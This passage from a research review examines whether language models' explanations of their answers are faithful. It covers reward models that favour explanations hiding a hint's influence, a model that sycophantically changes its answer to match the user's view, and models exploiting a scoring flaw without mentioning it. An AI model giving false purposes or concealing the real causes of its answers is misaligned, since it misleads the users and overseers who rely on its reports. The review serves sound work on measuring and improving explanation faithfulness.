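| BiasQA: stereotypical answer, without the profession | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In Math Book, accuracy rose when the model had the solution and rose even more when it didn't, so the benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 percentage points to 15.0. The reward model was therefore good at picking correct answers, whether or not it also favoured hidden use of the solutions. Favouring hidden use would be expected to raise accuracy and lower admissions. Admissions did fall, but only by one percentage point, which is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

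The BiasQA results are more convincing. Mentioning the profession increased stereotypical answers by 7.6 points with one response and by 20.9 points when the reward model selected the best of 16. The selected answers therefore depended much more on the stereotype, but admissions of this in the explanations rose by only 7 points.

### Training on the reward model's choices

The other method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones.

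Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct answer (or the stereotypical one, in BiasQA) only when it had the forbidden information, and the explanation did not mention using that information. With the Gemma reward model, training raised the share of unfaithful explanations in BiasQA from 13.7% to 20.8%. With a second reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, the share after training was 13.2%. The effect of preference training on faithfulness can therefore depend on which reward model the developer uses.

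In Math Book, the share rose only slightly, from 24.8% to 27.2% with the Gemma reward model and to 25.7% with the Llama one. These figures come from the model's single most likely response. When the researchers had the model write 16 responses to each prompt and counted the majority result, the Math Book share rose from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. In BiasQA, it rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the Gemma reward model but fell to 9.8% with the Llama one.

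Some of the explanations that count as unfaithful may have nothing to do with stereotypes. Before training, mentioning the profession raised the rate of stereotypical answers by only 4.8 points, yet 13.7% of explanations counted as unfaithful. Mentioning the profession must therefore have switched at least 8.9% of answers away from the stereotype. Small changes in wording probably caused many of the switches in both directions.

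The increase after training with the Gemma reward model is harder to dismiss. The profession now raised the rate of stereotypical answers by 17.6 points, so the model depended on it much more than before. Roughly 26% of the model's explanations mentioned using a stereotype, about the same share as before.

The model used to detect admissions was also less reliable in BiasQA. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 79% of a sample of 100 responses, compared with 95% in Math Book. Most of its errors in BiasQA were false reports of an admission, so the true share of unfaithful explanations may be higher than the share reported here.

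None of this shows that the reward models favoured purposes, because Ferreira and colleagues counted admissions and did not record what the models wrote in place of them. In one published BiasQA example, the model justifies "he" by saying that English traditionally uses it as the default pronoun. This gives a reason the answer might be acceptable but mentions no aim. The study supports the claim that ratings can reward explanations that hide causes, but it leaves open whether models hide them behind purposes, justifications or invented procedures.

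The results may also depend on the instruction not to use the information. A pharmacist who writes "probably A?" has not told the model to ignore the suggestion, so a reward model might be less likely to penalise an honest answer such as "I went with A because you suggested it".

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

Ferreira and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the reward model information that the response leaves out. The language model answers each prompt twice, once with the forbidden information and once without it. If the answers suggest the information made a difference, the researchers add a sentence to the response before scoring, in which the model appears to admit using it. The reward model can then penalise hidden use as it would an open admission.

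They tested two rules for adding the sentence. Under rule D, they added it whenever the two answers differed. Under rule C, they added it only when the forbidden information had also led to the correct or stereotypical answer. Rule D is easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing which answer the information favours.

With best-of-16 selection and the Gemma reward model, rule C removed 41% of the advantage the solutions gave in Math Book and 71% of the effect of the profession in BiasQA. Rule D removed 9% and 32%, respectively. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from marking for the reward model which responses had used the information, not just from the sentence's wording.

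For DPO, the table gives the share of unfaithful explanations before training, after ordinary training and after training with each rule.

| Setting and reward model | Before | Ordinary | Rule D | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, Llama, most likely response | 24.8% | 25.7% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| Math Book, Llama, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Math Book, Gemma, most likely response | 24.8% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 23.6% |
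| Math Book, Gemma, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| BiasQA, Llama, most likely response | 13.7% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| BiasQA, Llama, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| BiasQA, Gemma, most likely response | 13.7% | 20.8% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| BiasQA, Gemma, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

Both rules worked well in BiasQA, bringing the share below its starting level in every case. In Math Book, rule C helped a little and rule D hardly at all. By the majority measure, the model gave more unfaithful explanations in Math Book after every version of the training than before.

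The repair discourages use of the forbidden information more than it encourages honesty. The researchers added the sentence to a response whether or not the model had already admitted to using the information, so admitting it brought no advantage. That makes sense when the information is off limits, but if a pharmacist is happy for the model to consider a suggestion and only wants to know whether it did, the developer would need to reward the model for admitting it.

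Developers would also have to know in advance which part of a prompt to remove. This is easy for a planted solution but harder for a preference that shows only in the tone of a user's message. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models could find and rewrite such passages. Other ways of training models to explain themselves accurately don't use a reward model that reads explanations.

### Scoring only the final answer

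Developers can avoid rewarding attractive explanations by scoring only the final answer. This works for mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right. A correct answer earns the same reward whatever reasoning comes with it. In the worked example, the reward gap between explanations with and without a purpose would be zero, so training would not favour either directly.

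Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that a model trained mostly this way was more open about hints. When the hint was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but not R1's reasoning training. Repeating the opinion did not count as acknowledging its influence.

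Chua and Evans suggest that reward models may have taught the older kind of model to hide such influences. They had no access to the reward models developers had used, so they asked GPT-4o to rate responses from 0 to 10 for how well they followed the user's instructions. They compared pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, only one of which acknowledged the hint. Excluding ties, GPT-4o rated the response that did not acknowledge the hint higher 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the responses.

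If a reward model matched the 63% preference for silence, the Bradley–Terry gap would be about 0.53. Ideal training with β = 0.1 would then cut the rate of acknowledgment from 59% to less than 1%. Real training would probably not go that far, but the example shows that a moderate preference for silence could nearly eliminate honest reports.

GPT-4o may have been reacting to how confused the responses looked rather than to their honesty. A model that acknowledges the hint often writes that its own analysis favours one answer and then chooses the professor's, which is usually wrong in these tests. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison without a rule against using the solutions, the answers were correct and the reward model did not penalise admissions. Raters might accept "I followed your suggestion" when the answer is good, and object to it mainly when the rest of the response argues for a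 different answer.

The difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 could have other causes. Reasoning models write chains of thought two to five times as long, which gives them more room to mention a hint. DeepSeek also trained a version of Llama 70B to imitate R1's written reasoning, without R1's reinforcement learning. The imitation model acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, compared with almost never for the original Llama. A model can therefore learn much of this openness by imitation.

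When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, every model acknowledged the user's influence close to 0% of the time, even the models that were open about a professor's influence. This is discouraging for the pharmacist, whose hint is also a user's opinion. Chua and Evans speculate that training may make some influences seem more acceptable to mention than others.

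Pan and colleagues use the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. They consider it harder to fix than a bias towards length, because a reward model that is given only the text cannot compare the explanation with the process that produced the answer. They say that training on final answers avoids this pressure but does not make explanations reliably faithful. They cite a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which such training improved faithfulness at first and then stopped helping. When the training taught models to exploit a flaw in the scoring, the models did not become more likely to mention the flaw in their reasoning.

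Scoring only final answers can also reward a model for reaching the right answer in the wrong way. A Math Book model that copied the forbidden solution would earn full marks, and so would a painkiller model that followed a pharmacist who was usually right. Some developers penalise long responses, which could discourage honesty. When Chua and Evans chose the shorter of two responses, they picked the one that left out the hint 69% to 82% of the time.

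This kind of training might favour true purposes over false ones in a model's chain of thought. If writing "the aim is to keep the patient safe" led the model to check for liver disease before answering, it would get more answers right, and training would make that step more common. The stated purpose would then have helped to produce the answer. A purpose added after the model had chosen would bring no extra reward. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test would need cases with an agreed correct choice of drug, which pharmacists' questions do not always have.

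## Scoring and training explanations for accuracy

Developers can also score an explanation by how well it lets a reader predict the model's other answers, a property called counterfactual simulatability. This score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the explanation. Researchers first used it to measure how accurate models' explanations are, and have since begun to train models on it.

### Eagles and penguins

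*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for explanations in ordinary language. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about eagles was right.

The test has four steps:

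1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation might help with.
3. A reader who has seen the original question, answer and explanation predicts the model's answer to each new question, or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the new questions to the model and compare its answers with the predictions.

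An explanation's precision is the share of these predictions that are correct. Its generality is higher when the new questions differ more from each other, so an explanation that helps only with near-copies of one question has low generality.

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, precision was about 77% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models argue for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

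Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Each question had four explanations, from two models that each explained themselves in two ways, and they checked whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The average correlation was 0.012, or practically none. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388, so the raters agreed to some extent. They conclude that training on human approval may not make explanations more predictive.

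This result is directly relevant to what raters reward in preference training, since they also compare responses to the same request. But each precision score was based on only about five or six predictions, which makes the scores noisy. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so the real link between plausibility and precision could be somewhat stronger.

### Four changes to the pharmacist's request

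In the medicine case, an explanation that gives a false purpose can score well on this test if the new questions are too easy. Suppose the model, which follows the pharmacist's hint, receives four altered requests. The first three keep the words "probably A?".

| Altered request | Model's answer | Prediction from "to keep the patient safe" | Prediction from "because you suggested A" |
|---|---|---|---|
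| The patient also has a stomach ulcer | A | A | A |
| The patient takes more of the blood thinner | A | A | A |
| The patient is 85 years old | A | A | A |
| The words "probably A?" are missing | B | A | B |

The purpose explanation has a precision of 75%. A reader who saw no explanation and expected the same answer every time would do equally well, with three of the four cases right. The explanation based on the hint leads to the correct prediction in all four.

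The score depends heavily on which questions are asked. Without the last row, the false purpose would score 100%. Adding a fifth request that mentions severe liver disease would lower the score to 60%, because a reader who believed in the safety goal would expect B and the model would still answer A. A reader who just repeated the original answer would then score 80%, so the purpose explanation would be worse than no explanation.

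### Explanations against no explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* corrects for what readers could have guessed anyway. It compares predictions made with and without the explanation, using a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the table above, the gain is 0 for the purpose explanation and 1 for the explanation based on the hint. With the liver disease case added, the purpose explanation's gain is (0.6 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or −1.

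The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave a company. In most datasets, the altered question in each pair came from another real record that differed from the first in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped the five language models that made the predictions, reducing their mistakes by 11% to 36.5%.

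Most of that help didn't require any knowledge of the model's workings. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Google's Gemini 3 models, it fell from 32.9% to 30.2%. An outsider's guess was therefore roughly nine-tenths as useful as the model's own account. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often explain themselves much as an observer would. The model's own explanations still had a small advantage in all five model families.

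Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted incorrectly after reading them. One came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

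This closely parallels "to keep the patient safe", since both models cited a respectable principle that did not predict their answers when an unmentioned detail changed. But it is only one dilemma, and each model answered each version once. The average gain was lowest on moral dilemmas (6.0%) and highest on diagnosing diabetes (42.8%). If models cite principles and aims more often when answering moral questions, false ones may partly explain the low gain, but the researchers did not test this.

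The same paper includes some evidence against the worry about ratings. The researchers examined versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved at different points in its training, and the results suggest that faithfulness may increase during post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text. Those stages usually include training on preferences, but they also include other kinds of training that could account for the improvement.

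### Longer answers and human readers

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a page of medical advice, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into separate points and checks how many appear in the model's answer to a related request. If an explanation lists the key event and any quotations as things a news summary should include, the model's summary of another article should include them too. Annotators found 81% to 89% of the expected points in GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, but only 51% to 59% in its medical suggestions.

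The medical result is more relevant to the pharmacist but less certain. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the news explanations correctly, but 57% of the medical ones. New details can also change good advice. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who has chest pain during exercise, who should get a different answer if they add that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement. A model whose advice changes for that reason may still have explained its first answer well.

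Language models made most of the predictions in these studies, and people may benefit less from the same explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. When language models made the predictions, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one.

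One participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, which would also describe "to keep the patient safe". Their results are also a warning for developers who train models with an automated predictor, because an explanation that helps the predictor may not help a person much.

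### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts turned the prediction test into a training method, Counterfactual Simulation Training. As in the hint test, the model answers each question with and without a hint. A second language model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought from the hinted question and predicts the first model's answer without the hint. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

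When it is wrong, the model being trained rewrites its own reasoning to state that the hint influenced it, and tries up to ten times to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes faithful text more likely and unfaithful text less likely by minimising

−R × log p(faithful text) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful text))

where p is the probability that the model writes the text. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone.

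This method doesn't discourage a model from following hints. The painkiller model could keep choosing A whenever the pharmacist suggested it, as long as its reasoning made that clear. The model also loses reward for claiming to have followed a hint that made no difference, an error the ordinary hint test would miss.

Hase and Potts trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 640 to 1,000 questions from each of several datasets, on subjects including logic, ethics and law. To score the results, they multiplied two rates and took the square root. The first rate was how often the simulator detected a hint's influence when there was some, and the second was how often it correctly found none when there was none. For example, detecting 64% of real influences with no false alarms would give a score of 80%. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. Telling models to be faithful or describing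 the test to them helped much less.

The improvement carried over to kinds of hints that were not in the training data. A smaller model, trained on general exam questions with hints, also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including one of medical exam questions. But training barely helped with hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

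Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two datasets this was because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Training on hints didn't help with these other changes, nor did training on these changes help with hints. A model trained on hints might therefore learn to admit that it followed the pharmacist's suggestion and still explain other influences badly.

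In one example after training, a user asks whether she was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks she wasn't. The model writes that eating it was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes. It then says "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers no. The model thus names the user's opinion as the cause of its answer and agreeing with her as the purpose. That purpose fits how the model answers when the user's opinion is left out.

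### Rewards for mentioning what mattered

Cheah and colleagues used a simpler reward. They inserted a word or a biased opinion into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer. It received a reward of 1 for mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer or omitting one that had not, and 0 otherwise. They used equal numbers of both kinds of insertion, so a model that always mentioned the insertion would receive only half the possible reward.

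The measure of success was the correlation between how much an insertion influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model mentioned exactly the insertions that mattered. For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. The method also worked with opinions, though the paper reports identical scores for two training methods there, which may be a copying error.

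The other method trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to do this fairly well, with correlations of about 0.54 to 0.55 for inserted words, but still tended to omit the influence when asked to explain their answers. A model can apparently learn to recognise a cause without learning to mention it unprompted, so a developer who wants honest explanations may have to reward the explanations themselves.

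Models rewarded for mentioning influential insertions also did well on new datasets, but mostly failed to transfer what they learned between words and opinions. The one exception was Llama, which reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions after training only on words. Some of the overall gains may be misleading, because Cheah and colleagues identified the influential insertions before training and never updated the list. The model could have improved its score partly by changing its answers to match the list.

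The reward also has a loophole, because a program checked whether an explanation mentioned the insertion by searching for forms of the inserted word. "The word 'secretly' made no difference" would count as a mention even if adding the word had changed the answer. The researchers also did not have people rate the explanations, so it is unknown whether raters would like the more faithful ones less.

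### Learning from experiments on the model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of experiments. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints such as "Hint: A", then removed the hints and recorded how it answered. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing a hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

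Before training, the copy got both parts right only 8.9% of the time. It said the answer would change in just 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer would change in about half. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time. A Llama model with the same training reached 58.1%, which suggests that the copy's similarity to the model it was describing helped.

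Li and colleagues found a similar advantage on two other tasks. In one, the copy predicted how an answer would change if researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity, for instance by putting activity from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris. In the other, it described what kinds of text activated particular internal features. They trained a separate explainer for each task, so the results don't show that learning one task would help with another.

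The original model also stayed unchanged. A pharmacist would have to consult the trained copy to find out about the hint, because the model that chose the drug would explain itself no better than before. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could also train a model's behaviour to fit its explanation. In the medicine case, developers would train the model to choose B for patients with liver disease and to ignore bad hints, until its explanation, "to keep the patient safe", became true.

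### Ceilings, quiet and natural light

Reports of what a model values come closer to explanations by purpose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini random preferences and tested whether the models could describe them. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave each feature a random weight from −100 to 100 and trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

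They then asked each model how heavily it had weighed each feature when choosing as that character. The reported weights correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the preference training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most people want in a condo. They also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because they had made those choices in separate conversations.

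Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also made the models more accurate about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them, though Plunkett and colleagues claim only that it generalises "to at least some degree".

Reporting a large weight on ceiling height roughly amounts to giving high ceilings as the reason for choosing the condo, so this study is the best evidence so far that training can improve a model's reports of what it was choosing for. But those reports were numerical answers to direct questions. A model that can report its weights correctly when asked might still write something more appealing in an ordinary explanation, much as Cheah and colleagues' models recognised influences that they then failed to mention.

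### False purposes under these training methods

None of the four studies was designed to measure purposes in models' ordinary explanations, so it is uncertain whether their methods would make false purposes less common. Under Cheah and colleagues' reward, "I chose A to keep the patient safe, and because you wrote 'probably A?'" would earn full marks if the hint had changed the answer, even if the stated purpose were false.

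Counterfactual Simulation Training could penalise it, but only if some of the altered requests make safety and the hint point to different drugs, as in the goal-change test. With severe liver disease in the notes, a simulator that believed the stated purpose would predict B and be wrong, so the purpose would lower the reward. Removing the hint would not be enough, because the simulator could use the second half of the sentence and ignore the first.

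### A proposed two-by-two test

The following experiment is a proposal. It would test whether a stated purpose makes raters more forgiving of a false cause, using four explanations of the same answer:

| | True cause | False cause |
|---|---|---|
| **No purpose** | "I chose A because you wrote 'probably A?'" | "I chose A because it came first in the list." |
| **Purpose** | "To keep the patient safe, I chose A because you wrote 'probably A?'" | "To keep the patient safe, I chose A because it came first in the list." |

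People and reward models would rate these explanations for many different requests. The penalty for a false cause is the average rating with a true cause minus the average with a false one. Suppose explanations without a purpose averaged 5.0 out of 7 with a true cause and 4.0 with a false one, while those with a purpose averaged 5.4 and 5.2. The penalty would shrink from 1.0 to 0.2, as expected if the attenuation effect extended from missing detail to false causes.

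Raters can't penalise a false cause they can't recognise. One group of raters should therefore see a short record of the model's answers over repeated runs with the hint removed and with the list reversed. A second group should see only the request, answer and explanation, as raters normally do. Any difference in how the second group rates true and false causes would reflect how plausible the causes sound.

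People may also find "because you wrote 'probably A?'" more believable than "because it came first in the list", whichever is true. Half of the cases should therefore come from a model that follows hints and half from one that picks the first drug listed, so that each explanation is true in half of them. The explanations without a purpose should include a neutral phrase of similar length, since raters and reward models often give longer text higher scores.

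If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers would need about 280 independent ratings of each of the four kinds of explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect, such as a half-point drop in the penalty. Reward models score on different scales, so researchers could convert the models' scores into the probability of choosing one explanation over another before comparing them with people's judgments.

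Including a purpose might also raise every rating without changing the penalty for a false cause. If it raised the ratings of both explanations in the example by 1.2 points, the penalty would still be 1.0, but a false cause with a purpose would score 5.2, higher than the 5.0 for a true cause without one. Preference training could then favour the false explanation even though raters penalised false causes as much as before. The researchers should therefore report all four averages as well as the change in the penalty.

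The experiment could also measure what people do after reading an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) argues for valuing explanations by how much they improve a particular decision. In its example, a doctor deciding on a biopsy scores 1 for finding a disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and something in between for not doing a biopsy. A pharmacist could similarly decide whether to check the patient's notes before dispensing A, with points for catching a dangerous choice and a small deduction for each check. If the explanation "to keep the patient safe" led pharmacists to skip checks they needed, it would score badly even if they liked it.

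### Reporting aim and cause separately

Developers could also ask a model to state separately what its answer was meant to achieve (the aim) and what in the request, if changed, would have changed the answer (the cause). The model then couldn't give an appealing aim in place of a cause. In the medicine case, an accurate report might read "Aim: to agree with your suggestion. Cause: you wrote 'probably A?', and otherwise I would have chosen B."

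A developer could then test each statement separately, removing the hint to check the stated cause and changing the goal to check the stated aim. The developer could reward the cause statement only for accuracy and keep human ratings for the rest of the response. Asking about the cause and the aim separately would also avoid the ambiguity of "why?".

The evidence for this idea is indirect. In one answer, the trained model in the donut example stated its own judgment, the user's influence and its aim of agreeing, though nobody asked it for separate statements. Cheah and colleagues found that models could identify influences they hadn't mentioned, which suggests that a direct question may bring out information that an open explanation omits.

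A direct question may not be enough to get an accurate explanation from a model without special training. Li and colleagues directly asked a Qwen3-8B model without such training what removing the hint would do, and it was nearly always wrong. A form with a space for the cause might only lead such a model to invent one, and readers might trust the invented cause more because the form looked like a technical report.

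Asking a model to explain its answer could also change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking models for explanations made their answers less accurate. The pharmacist's model should therefore choose a drug first and explain the choice afterwards, and any test of the explanation should use the same order.
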